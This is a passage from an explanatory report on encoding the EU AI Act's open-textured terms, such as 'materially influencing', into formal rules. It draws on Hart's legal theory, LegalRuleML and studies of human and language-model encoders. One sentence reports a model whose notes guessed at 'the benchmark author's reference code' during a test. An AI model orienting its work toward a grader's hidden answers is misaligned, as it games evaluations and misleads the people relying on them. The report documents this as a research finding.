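DPV's regular releases give it a better chance of keeping up with the law. According to DPVCG's *Releases* page, its AI Act extension is marked "stable" in release 2.2, and the related *AI Technology Concepts* extension has reached 2.3. "Stable" describes the state of the vocabulary, not its agreement with current law, so a company should compare a term with the amended Act before relying on it.

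## Terms that legislators left open on purpose

Nothing in the Act prescribes the severity label "extremely high" that Golpayegani and colleagues used to encode "significant harm". Legislators could have written a scale of severity into the law and didn't, just as they set no amount of influence for "materially influencing" a decision. An encoder who treats every such phrase as a gap to fill can end up changing the law, so it helps to ask first what makes a phrase unclear:

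- An ambiguous phrase has two or more separate readings. "Varying levels of autonomy" can refer to levels within one system or to differences between systems. Once someone picks a reading, the ambiguity is gone.
- A vague phrase has one meaning but no sharp border. "Some reasonable degree" of independence is vague, and there are no rival readings to choose between.
- A general phrase covers many different things, sometimes with a perfectly clear border. "Machine-based system" covers laptops and quantum computers alike, and one broad class is enough to encode it.
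- A delegating phrase leaves the matter to a later decision-maker. Article 6(6) does this openly by empowering the Commission to add filter conditions. Legislators do it tacitly with words like "reasonable" and "fair", which, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), give courts discretion to decide case by case.

A phrase can belong to several of these groups. "Materially influencing" is vague about the amount of influence, and it also delegates the first judgement to the provider.

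Open texture is a related idea from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that even a term that looks precise can become vague in an unforeseen case. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* mentions Waismann's examples of a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. People define gold well enough to tell it from other metals, without considering every strange way it might behave. Computers grown from living cells raise the same difficulty for the word "machine".

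### Hart's vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he compares two ways of teaching a rule. One father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch. Another tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat in church. The first boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat afterwards. Hart argues that the second boy's rule will also leave some cases unclear, even though it seems to leave nothing to guess.

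Hart's main example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of its features, so there are reasons for and against calling them vehicles. Canons of interpretation can reduce these doubts but not remove them, because the canons also consist of general words that need interpreting. Whoever decides has to ask whether the new case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, and the answer is "in effect a choice".

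Hart doubts that better drafting could fix this, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who banned cars from the park preferred quiet to motoring. They never thought of a child's electric toy car, so they never decided whether quiet also mattered more than the child's pleasure, and someone has to decide that when the first toy car arrives.

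He then describes a vice he calls formalism or conceptualism, which is to insist that certain features of the plain case are both necessary and sufficient, whatever else a new case is like and whatever the social consequences. The ≡ in the definition of *AISystem* has the same effect. It makes results predictable, but it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

In the extreme version, which Hart calls the jurists' "heaven of concepts", a term has the same meaning in every rule of the legal system. People who build ontologies are tempted towards this because reusing one class across several laws is good engineering. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects drafting comments from 21 member states on the Digital Omnibus, Germany likewise asks that "biometric data" in the AI Act simply refer to the GDPR's definition.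 That definition covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, a condition that the AI Act's own definition did not contain. The narrower meaning may suit data protection, but it was not chosen with emotion recognition in mind, and under it a webcam program that reads the moods of people it cannot identify might no longer count as an emotion recognition system.

According to Hart, every legal system balances people's need for rules they can safely apply to themselves against their need to leave some questions for later. He describes several techniques for reaching this compromise, and the AI Act uses all of them. Where cases vary unpredictably, a legislature can set a general standard, such as a "fair rate", and let an administrative body work out the details. The Commission's power over the filter conditions resembles this. Where cases vary but people share a sense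 of what is reasonable, the law can let individuals judge first and courts correct them afterwards, as it does with negligence. Providers who rely on the filter are in roughly that position.

A fixed rule works when one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, as killing does, or when people mainly need a definite line. The law can prescribe either side of the road, for example, as long as it prescribes one. The compute threshold for systemic risk is partly this kind of line. France proposed raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations because the existing figure no longer reflected the state of the art. Article 51 still uses 10²⁵. An encoder could have used the same axiom for either number, but "materially influencing" provides no comparable threshold to encode.

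Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, disputed Hart's account even for plain cases. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without considering the ban's purpose. Similarly, the Commission excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, though it concedes that they may technically rely on machine learning. If Fuller is right, an encoder should make even the rules for plain cases defeasible.

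### Why the Act has open terms

The best-documented reason for leaving a term open is changing technology. Recital 12 calls for a clear definition of an AI system that also provides "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field". These two aims are in tension, and the European Commission leans towards flexibility. In paragraph 6 of its guidelines, the Commission cites the recital and warns that the definition should not be "applied mechanically", since each system needs an assessment of its specific characteristics. In paragraph 62, it concludes that neither an "automatic determination" nor an exhaustive list of systems inside or outside the definition is possible. An encoding can be consistent with both paragraphs if a person first judges whether a system meets the doubtful conditions.

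Under paragraph 42, whether a system counts as AI can depend on how long people have used it. Many years of established use is one indication that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. A technique that counts as AI today could therefore lose that status by 2040, even if neither the Act nor the software changes. If an encoder listed the AI techniques of 2026, the ontology would not reflect such a change.

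Some questions are also easier to answer for a particular case than in general. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as words that are meant to resist formalization. It classes tax, data protection and rules for operating machines as fields that software can handle, and constitutional interpretation as one that it can't. The AI Act contains both a numerical compute threshold and the word "materially", so it fits neither group, and anyone encoding it has to decide phrase by phrase what to encode.

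Legislators may also choose an open word because they cannot agree on a precise one. They seldom put such motives in writing, but the member states' comments on one proposal come close to doing so. The proposal let companies process sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to detect bias in more kinds of AI systems. The draft under discussion allowed this only where "strictly necessary". The Netherlands welcomed the stricter wording, and Sweden wanted "strictly" deleted. Belgium asked what strict necessity meant, Ireland asked how anyone could meet that standard for systems that are not high-risk, and Portugal asked whether the Commission would publish guidelines on assessing it. Governments were negotiating over a word whose meaning several of them considered unsettled. Someone encoding the term can record little more than that whatever is strictly necessary is also necessary.

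### Two drafts of one prohibition

The same comments show governments still negotiating a definition. After users of the Grok AI system produced and spread fake intimate images, Spain proposed adding a new prohibited practice to Article 5 and called its proposal a red line. France also supported a ban, but with different wording.

Spain's version covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, audio or video of identifiable people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without their explicit consent. The false appearance must be the system's objective or effect, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. France's version covers systems "designed to generate or alter sexually explicit content without consent" and, separately, systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material. The French wording has no harm condition and depends on what a system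 is designed to do, while the Spanish wording also includes a system's effects.

| System | Spanish wording | French wording |
|---|---|---|
| An app built to make fake nude pictures of real people | Prohibited, if significant harm is likely | Prohibited |
| A general image editor that users turn to the same purpose | Prohibited, if significant harm is likely | Not prohibited, unless its developers designed it for this |
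| A generator of fake videos that show real people as hospital patients | Prohibited, if significant harm is likely | Not prohibited |

Both governments wanted to stop the app in the first row, so a negotiator who looked only at that row might have thought the drafts equivalent. Writing the two versions as conditions and testing a few products against them quickly shows the difference, but not which version is better. Spain's version covers more but depends on the vague terms "significant harm" and "otherwise private". France's is narrower, and a provider can try to avoid the ban by denying any such design.

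Elsewhere, governments asked for more precision. Germany wanted the Act to specify that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it fine-tunes the model using more than a third of the original training compute. Ireland proposed defining "financial institution" by a list of regulations. Both proposals would be easy to encode. Germany also complained that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define safety components differently.

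The July amendment narrowed the concept of a safety component but left some doubt. The European Parliament summarizes the narrowed concept as covering only systems likely to harm the health and safety of people or property. The mention of property gives some support to counting the optimiser that could only flood an empty cellar as a safety component, but the summary is not legally binding.

### Ways to encode "materially influencing"

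One option is to leave the phrase undefined and let a person decide. The ontology then contains a class for systems that materially influence decisions, and someone enters for each product whether it belongs there. The entry should include that person's name and role, the date and the reasons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators think only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, while a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker. This approach leaves the phrase as open as legislators made it, but the reasoner's proof can then support its most contested step only by citing the person who decided it.

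An encoder can also record several readings separately. OASIS designed LegalRuleML to support this because legal documents are often "left ambiguous on purpose" and their users may interpret them in incompatible ways. Its Alternatives element groups mutually exclusive renderings of the same source. Each rendering may be a single rule or a set of rules, and two sets may overlap. The standard does not explain how the readings arise. A separate Context element selects the rendering that applies, and other elements record its author, authority, jurisdiction and dates.

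Influence comes in amounts, so it could be encoded as a degree of membership, but the Act requires a yes or a no. If officials decided the same 100 cases with and without a tool and 12 decisions changed, the tool could be assigned a degree of 0.12. The encoder would still have to invent a cut-off, such as 0.1, for "material" influence. The score may also be a poor description of the tool's effect on the 12 people whose results changed. The provider also has to classify the system before selling it. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* (2026) notes that a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet, so data from real use may not exist. Degrees are wrong for an ambiguous phrase, because if a tool is exempt on one reading and high-risk on the other, a score of 0.5 describes neither.

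The remaining option is to model the arguments for and against. A provider could point to human review, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and an authority could respond with the narrow interpretation of the filter that Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* (2026) highlights. A program can store these arguments and work out which ones counter which, but a person still has to weigh them.

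*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests limiting software to checking whether an argument about an open term addresses every required factor, in the right order and with valid deductive steps, and leaving the outcome to people. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* questions even the premise of such a check, because open-textured terms do not break down into well-defined factors. A partial check still looks feasible for the filter. The draft guidelines supply some factors, such as ranking and human review, and software could flag an assessment that ignored them. An assessment that passed could still be wrong, because the list of factors is incomplete.

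### A summary tool in a benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office wants a tool that summarizes each 30-page claim in one page for the officer who decides it. Assessing eligibility for public benefits is an Annex III use, so r₁ makes the tool high-risk unless the filter applies. Assume the tool profiles nobody and its provider has explained why.

The relevant filter condition is (d), on preparatory tasks. In the Commission's examples, pointing an officer to legal provisions is preparatory, but recommending an outcome is not. A summary falls somewhere between the two. It recommends nothing, but the officer may never notice a fact that it leaves out. The provider's instructions require officers to read the full file before they decide.

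With the first approach, a named person p judges whether the influence is material:

PreparatoryTask(x), JudgedImmaterial(x, p) ⇒ MeetsFilterCondition(x)

Ms Varga, the provider's head of compliance, judges the influence immaterial because of the instruction about the full file. The rule therefore applies, so r₂ defeats r₁ and the tool is not high-risk. The explanation cites Article 6(3) and, for the deciding step, names Ms Varga and gives her reason. If nobody had made the judgement, the rule would not apply and the tool would stay high-risk. If a market surveillance authority disagrees with her, replacing her entry removes the exemption without changing any rule.

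To record rival readings, the encoder instead writes rules for when influence is material, and any tool that meets one of them fails the filter:

m₁: SelectsEvidence(x) ⇒ MateriallyInfluences(x)

m₂: RecommendsOutcome(x) ⇒ MateriallyInfluences(x)

m₃: SelectsEvidence(x), SummaryMaySuffice(x) ⇒ MateriallyInfluences(x)

The strict reading consists of m₁ and m₂. On that reading, a tool has material influence as soon as it selects what the officer sees. The lenient reading consists of m₂ and m₃, so selecting evidence counts only if the officer may decide from the summary alone. Both contain m₂, and LegalRuleML allows alternatives to share a rule in this way. With all the facts on record, the results are:

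| Tool | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Points to the relevant legal provisions | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Summarizes the claim; the officer must read the full file | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Summarizes the claim; the officer may decide from the summary | High-risk | High-risk |
| Recommends an outcome | High-risk | High-risk |

The readings differ on one of the four tools. Software can give a firm answer for the other three and report that the fourth depends on a disputed point of law. That answer is more informative than Ms Varga's "no" but less useful to her, because she still has to decide whether to prepare for the high-risk duties. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten open terms with two readings each produce 1,024.

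The lenient reading also replaces one unclear term with another. An officer who skims 30 pages in two minutes has opened the file, but it is unclear whether she has "read" it. As Hart pointed out, rules of interpretation need interpreting too. A sensible compromise is to write out the readings for the few terms that decide many cases, have a named person choose one for each product, and keep the rejected reading in the file.

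### The encoder's authority

None of this entitles the encoder to decide what "materially" means. Legislators left that to providers, authorities and courts, and an engineer who builds m₃ into a product for 400 companies has interpreted the word for all of them. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the provision it implements, and that self-executing code leaves no room to disagree about what a norm means. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the languages themselves, because a formal rule can apply to someone's behaviour only after somebody has described that behaviour in the rule's own terms, typically numbers.

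Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the third-party check if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Ireland's comments point out that it is ambiguous whether such a product is still "required to undergo" the check, which determines whether AI in it can be high-risk by the product route. According to Ireland, the Commission's online compliance checker counts these products as requiring the check, but neither the Act nor the proposed amendment clarified this. ComReg, the Irish communications regulator, had already raised the effect on how many radio products count as high-risk. Ireland asked the legislators to settle the question in the law.

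The same episode supports the usual defence of encoding, that it makes interpretive choices visible and open to challenge. Ireland could object because the checker displayed its interpretation in plain words. Anyone who applies the Act to a radio or a summary tool has to interpret it, and a compliance officer who does so in a private memo, or without noticing, is harder to correct. Critics can read an encoded rule and test it on other cases. The rule also doesn't have to replace the legal text. OASIS treats that text as the only binding element, and *Law at the Speed of AI* pairs coded rules with provisions that stay in natural language and are interpreted in the ordinary legal way.

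The strength of this defence depends on who encodes the terms and who can inspect the encoding. It works well for a provider that encodes the assessment of its own product, because the provider must make and document that assessment under the Act anyway. It works less well for a vendor with 400 customers, because its choice of reading begins to resemble rule-making. Such a vendor could publish its readings, let customers switch between them and invite objections, much as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. If the product returns only "high-risk" or "not high-risk" and its rules are secret, outsiders can't see or contest the choice, and the original objection stands.

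People affected by a decision are in a weaker position than customers. If a summary omits the document that would have decided a benefits claimant's case, she will probably never hear of m₃, even if the provider has published it. She can contest the choice only if someone tells her about the tool and she has a way to appeal.

Publishing an interpretation does not justify it when the law assigns the decision to a specific body. Only the Commission can add a condition to the filter, and only under Article 6(6). An encoder who adds a fifth condition because it seems reasonable has made an error of law, even if the documentation explains the addition clearly.

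## What earlier projects to encode law have shown

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so there are no decided cases to test an encoding against. But computer scientists and lawyers have encoded older statutes on nationality, benefits, copyright and data protection. Their results give evidence on whether encoding finds real faults in a law, whether separate encoders agree, and whether people keep using the encoded rules.

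### A nationality law in Prolog

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language that consists of if-then rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) report in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that the program had about 500 rules. Sadri had no expert legal help. The team picked this law partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet, which made it easier to encode.

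Section 1(2) of the Act protects abandoned babies. Unless someone shows the contrary, the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a parent who was a British citizen or settled there. A literal translation of "unless the contrary is shown" contains two negations:

not (not QualifyingParent(x)) → Citizen(x)

Prolog treats "not" as "there is no proof that". If both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so the inner "not" succeeds, the outer one fails, and the baby gets no citizenship. The Act is meant to grant citizenship in this case. Sergot and colleagues changed the inner condition so that the program rejects the baby's claim only after someone has identified both parents and established that neither qualifies.

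Encoding this rule revealed that the Act has no provision for what happens if the parents turn up years later and neither qualifies, which removes the ground for the child's citizenship. The encoded rules also needed a date on which a person becomes a citizen. The Act doesn't include one, so the encoders chose the date of birth for most people and the date of discovery for abandoned babies.

People noticed both faults while writing rules. The program could not have reported a contradiction, because this form of Prolog has no negative conclusions, so two rules can never contradict each other. The team found less imprecision than it expected and could usually tell what the drafters meant where the text was ambiguous.

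The program treated vague conditions as true and attached them to its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This approach would suit the AI Act too. A compliance tool could report that a product is exempt if its summaries do not materially influence the decision. That is more useful than "unknown", and it still leaves a person to judge whether the condition holds.

### Faults in laws and faults in other programs

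*Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, presents a programming language for laws such as France's family benefit rules, which legislators have been amending for most of a century. The paper uses the language to encode the whole benefit calculation, which comes from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding takes about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Close inspection turned up a discrepancy with OpenFisca, an open-source calculator for taxes and benefits. The error was in OpenFisca rather than in the law. According to Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, OpenFisca had left out a rule, while the Catala version matched the official simulator.

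Researchers who later worked on French housing benefits found many small choices of interpretation, but Bae notes that they did so through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs. Such choices can matter a great deal. In a study of Italy's electoral law that Bae also summarises, applying competing readings of the law to the 2022 data changes which deputies are elected, and one reading reproduces the official result.

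These projects found gaps, ambiguities and mistakes in other software, but none found a statute that flatly contradicts itself. The contradiction in the Commission's guidelines, which describe some systems both as able to infer and as doing only basic data processing, therefore looks unusual.

Some newer systems would hide such a contradiction. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model encodes financial statutes and a solver checks whether the encoded provisions can all hold at once. If they cannot, the system revises the encoding until they can. This is often the right response, because many contradictions come from encoding errors. But when the contradiction is in the statute itself, the system changes what the law says in the encoding and leaves no record of the problem. It would be safer to stop at each contradiction and show a lawyer the provisions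 that produced it.

### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, gave the same provisions to three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding Australian law. The assistants wrote their rules in Turnip, which combines defeasible and deontic logic. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research and parody. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of atoms, the basic true-or-false statements that rules combine. Then they separately encoded three other sections of the Act.

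To score a pair of coders, the researchers counted the atoms or rules that both had written and divided by the average number per coder. They scored everything again after cleaning the files, which meant standardising capitals and tenses, removing words like "the" and repairing rules that would not run. The averages over the three pairs were:

| | Week 1, as written | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, as written | Week 2, cleaned |
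|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Shared rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The zero overstates the coders' disagreement, because the program compared strings of text. For the research exception, one coder wrote a single atom for "research or study" and another wrote eight narrower ones. For a right that covers literary works "other than a computer program", one coder put "not a computer program" among the conditions, and another wrote a separate exception with a priority. Both versions of that rule would give the same answer about any ordinary novel or program, but the comparison counted them as different. The scores therefore measure shared wording and don't show how often the coders would have decided a case differently.

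Even so, the experiment supports agreeing on a vocabulary before anyone writes rules. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting, because there were only three coders and the provisions changed between the weeks. More than 60% of the rules also still failed to match, even with an agreed vocabulary and cleaned files. AIRO, VAIR and DPV could supply common terms for encoding the AI Act, but two teams using them might still write different tests for high-risk status.

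### Comparing decisions instead of wording

A better way to test agreement is to look for cases where two encodings give different results. If the encodings are formulas *f* and *g* over the same conditions, they disagree wherever exactly one of them is true, written *f* ⊕ *g*. A solver can list the smallest sets of facts that force a disagreement.

Take the two main readings of Article 6(3), for an Annex III system that profiles nobody. To exempt the system, the Commission's reading requires only C, that it meets a filter condition, and the literal reading also requires N, that it poses no significant risk. The disagreement is

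C ⊕ (C ∧ N) = C ∧ ¬N

so the readings part ways only over systems that meet a condition and still pose a significant risk, as the duplicate detector for asylum files might. A lawyer who sees that single case knows exactly what the choice between the readings is about.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) applied this method to ten EU provisions that nine language models had each encoded. The models used different names for the same conditions, so one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, first matched the names. Of the 304 pairs of encodings with enough shared structure for a meaningful comparison, roughly half disagreed about at least one case. Pairs that shared more structure did not have noticeably fewer disagreements.

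One of the ten provisions was Article 5 of the AI Act, which among other things bans systems that infer race from biometric data. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired datasets and law enforcement. Eight of the models disagreed about a system that infers race from faces for the police. Four treated police use as a separate exception, while the other four also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. A consistency check would have missed this ambiguity because each encoding is consistent by itself.

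Comparing models' encodings with each other does not reveal mistakes they share, as Vernie and Grabmair illustrate with the EU directive on unfair contract terms. Under the directive, a term that a company drafted in advance counts as one that the customer had no chance to negotiate. Two models wrongly turned this into a definition, as if only pre-drafted terms could count. Language models learn from much the same texts, so they may well share errors more often than human encoders from different countries would. The models also received only the provision, without recitals or guidelines, and a lawyer with the full material might have disagreed with them less or in other places.

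### Language models as encoders

Language models can now write legal rules as code that usually runs, so this is no longer the hard part of encoding law. *Closing the Loop* cites a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports that nearly all of GPT-4o's Python versions of 13 US state laws on data breaches compiled. Newer models have since surpassed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

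*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether the rules are right. Graus had an unusually good reference for comparison, 95 decision models that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether an activity needs a permit or a notification. GPT-5.1 wrote its own versions from the legal text. Where a model's inputs were simple enough, Graus ran both versions on every combination of inputs, 13,080 in all. The generated versions gave the official answer in 51% to 53% of the combinations, averaged over 58 models.

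That is a weak result, since random guessing would match the models with yes-or-no answers half the time, and GPT-5.1 managed about 60% on those. Graus had also told it which inputs and outputs to use. However, the test gave absurd combinations of facts the same weight as common ones, and in the best of five attempts 19 of the 58 generated models matched the official one completely.

Structural similarity to the official model was a poor guide to whether a generated model would give the same results. A generated model for wind-turbine noise had much the same structure as the official one but agreed with it in only 30% of cases. Another, for alarm systems, had two decision steps where the official model had nine, yet agreed with it in every case. A reviewer who judges an encoding by whether it seems to follow the statute could easily accept the first model and reject the second.

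In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft scenarios, rules and facts for GDPR articles, and four others score them for relevance, form, logic and legal accuracy. From the 400 samples that passed, six human annotators picked 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then checked. The good cases mostly involved rights with a short list of explicit conditions. In the bad cases, the logic was usually sound, but the model had drawn the boundaries of the categories in the wrong place.

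In one case that the encoding gets wrong, a manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. The provider may process their medical data under an exception for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for anxiety scores and medication records. The encoding permits this too, because it treats the whole programme as one actor. An encoding of the AI Act could make the same mistake by extending a component's exemption under the filter to the larger system that uses its output.

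Such errors are easy to miss. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 was asked to translate just four legal statements into logic, and three of its failures went unnoticed until the paper was being prepared. A solver helps with a different problem. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models often concluded that a legal text supported a statement when the text left the matter open. A solver working from a formal translation of the same text returned "neutral" much more often. That caution is desirable, but a solver applies a mistranslated rule in the same way as a correct one.

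### Grading rules against the world

Most studies grade an encoding against the answers of someone who has read the same law. Bae tested what difference this makes, using the Korean definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Listed companies in Korea disclose in their annual reports whether they meet it, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly statements from 1,677 companies. Bae wrote one rule by hand and had four language models write others. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average results were:

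| Legal text given to the model | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions chosen by Bae's search software | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The best rules matched Bae's own reading almost perfectly, but they matched what companies reported only about nine times in ten, as did Bae's rule (89.1%). Supplying the right provisions improved accuracy over supplying no text by 5 percentage points when measured against Bae's reading, but by only 2.4 when measured against company reports. Some of the apparent skill was therefore agreement with Bae's reading. In a related test on German law, one model's notes included guesses about "the benchmark author's reference code".

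The company reports are self-assessments, so some of the remaining 11% may be the companies' errors. In a sample of the disagreements, about a third pointed to a requirement that Bae's rule omits, that the company be independent of larger groups. The records still provided a test of one transitional provision that has two plausible interpretations. The interpretations differ for 189 of the yearly statements, and the companies' statements fit Bae's interpretation in 130 of them. Bae adds that only a court could settle what the provision means.

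### Which encodings stay in use

The British Nationality Act program never went into service, and its developers had not meant it to. They got about 150 of the 500 rules running on a small computer and then moved on to other laws. DAPRECO, an encoding of the GDPR, was more ambitious. Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020) describe it as a set of LegalRuleML rules on top of PrOnto, an ontology of privacy concepts. OASIS recommends the same separation of rules from definitions. Researchers still build on DAPRECO, and the Wolfram Language paper reuses its logic, but this is not evidence that any company uses DAPRECO to check its compliance.

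The Catala encoding of family benefits has powered an online simulator. *DueList* (2026) makes an unplanned use of such work, taking parts of French benefits and inheritance law in Catala as test problems for solvers. The Dutch decision models are the clearest case of lasting use, as citizens and businesses consult them every day.

A plausible explanation is that encodings stay in use when an organisation constantly needs their answers and pays someone to maintain them. This is true of tax offices and permit portals, but not of a research group whose grant has ended. There is little evidence for this explanation, though, because people rarely publish papers about abandoned software.

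An encoding that is in use can also be inaccurate. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Because the system was in use, its legal errors led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

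### From counting children to judging purposes

Tax and benefit laws suit encoding because most of the facts they depend on are easy to establish, such as whether a family has three dependent children. One of the Dutch models checks whether a wind turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, belongs to a wind farm of three or more, and stands in the North Sea. The AI Act's compute thresholds are similar, so experience with tax software probably transfers to them. The high-risk test, however, starts from a provider's description of what a product is for, and the filter then requires a judgement about the product's role in a decision.

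German hospitals must perform certain operations a minimum number of times a year, a rule that is easy to encode. But a hospital below the minimum can stay entitled to perform them, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. Over the four years that Bae studied, the share of below-threshold sites that were entitled rose from 34% to 64%, as the rules changed how insurers were to apply this standard. Nobody could have predicted that rise from an encoding of the threshold. The meaning of "materially influencing" in Article 6 could shift in the same way once authorities start to apply it, so an encoding that was accurate in 2028 might be wrong by 2031 even if the text of the article stayed the same.

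The findings about encoders should also apply to AI regulation, probably more strongly. Language models and people diverge over wind turbines and copyright exceptions, and there is no reason to expect more agreement about purposes. Producing independent encodings of Article 6 and using a solver to find cases where they give different results would identify, with little effort, the words a lawyer should examine.

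The AI Act has no official calculator against which to test an encoding, as French benefits did, and no equivalent yet of the Korean reports. The closest substitute may be the registrations that providers must file when they rely on the filter, but these will be weaker evidence. A Korean company that reports that it is too large gives up tax and financing benefits, so its statement is credible, whereas a provider that registers an exemption avoids a set of duties. An encoding that agreed with every registration might therefore only reproduce the classifications that providers hope are correct.

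## Tracing an encoding to its source and through amendments

Anyone who finished encoding Article 6 in June 2026 had to revise the encoding in July, when the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk rules. Encoders can easily find which encoded rules to revise only if each one links to the legal text it came from. Auditors need the same links because they have to check a company's answer against the law as it stood when the company gave it.

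### What an audit record contains

Suppose a gas boiler contains an AI component that learns when a household gets up and goes out, and sets the heating times to match. In December 2026 the boiler's maker concludes that the product route does not make this scheduler high-risk. A full record of that conclusion could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The scheduler is not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
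| Provisions | Article 6(1); Article 3(14), the definition of a safety component |
| Version of the law | The AI Act as amended with effect from 27 July 2026 |
| Reading | Matching the heating to people's habits does not prevent or mitigate a risk (Jonas Weber, in-house lawyer, 3 November 2026) |
| Facts | The manual states no other purpose; in the hazard analysis, a fault causes only discomfort or higher bills; the scheduler is not itself a regulated product |
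| Derivation | No protective purpose, so no safety function; no safety function and no dangerous fault, so no safety component; neither a safety component nor a regulated product, so not high-risk by this route |

Software can fill in some of these entries. A justification, a minimal set of axioms that entails a conclusion, already lists the axioms, and if each axiom is labeled with its provision and version, the software can copy those too. People have to supply the interpretation of the provision and record where the facts came from.

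Separate entries are useful when one of them turns out to be wrong. If a new hazard analysis finds a dangerous fault, the maker corrects one fact and runs the rules again. If a court rejects Weber's reading, the software can find every other product whose record relies on it.

Conclusions from defeasible rules need a longer record because they also depend on rules that did not apply. The tool that flags missing fields in job applications is exempt under r₂ only as long as nobody proves profiling, so the record of that exemption should include r₃ and why r₃ did not apply. An undecided result has no derivation, so its record should list the missing facts instead.

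### Sources, people and dates in LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML has elements for most of these entries. A file lists its legal sources once, near the top, and separate associations link them to the rules. OASIS wants these links partly because legal texts change and the rules usually can't be updated automatically to match. A link can connect a single condition in a rule to a single sentence or word of the law. In the rule for safety components, for example, *NeedsThirdPartyCheck(y)* would link to Article 6(1)(b) and to the new Article 6(1c), which narrows it.

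The source also needs a date, because "Article 3(14)" refers to different wording before and after 27 July 2026. In one of OASIS's examples, the identifier used to cite a section of an Australian code includes the date 30 May 2012.

To record authorship, the standard separates the agent from the function in which the agent acts. OASIS gives the example of filtering for rules that President Obama modelled as chief executive rather than as commander-in-chief. An agent can also be a bot, so a file could show that a language model drafted a rule and a named lawyer endorsed it. Two other elements record the authority behind a norm and the norm's jurisdiction. For the AI Act, the jurisdiction is usually the EU, but each member state sets its own rules on penalties, so an encoding of those rules needs a national entry.

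LegalRuleML separately records when a norm is in force, when it has its intended effect and when it applies. For example, the ban on "nudification" apps has been in force since 27 July 2026 but has applied only since 2 December. The standard also separates these dates from dates in a rule's content, such as a tax return deadline.

A file can also record when someone created an entry. In June 2026 it was correct to record that the high-risk rules for CV sorters would apply from 2 August 2026. An encoder who overwrites that entry when the date changes can no longer explain why a company was rushing to comply in June. It is better to give the old entry an end date and add a new one.

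### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal, the EU's record of legislation, on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July. People encoding the law should take such dates from the Official Journal, because even good summaries can contain mistakes. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, although Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

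These changes affect the Act's categories most:

| Change | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
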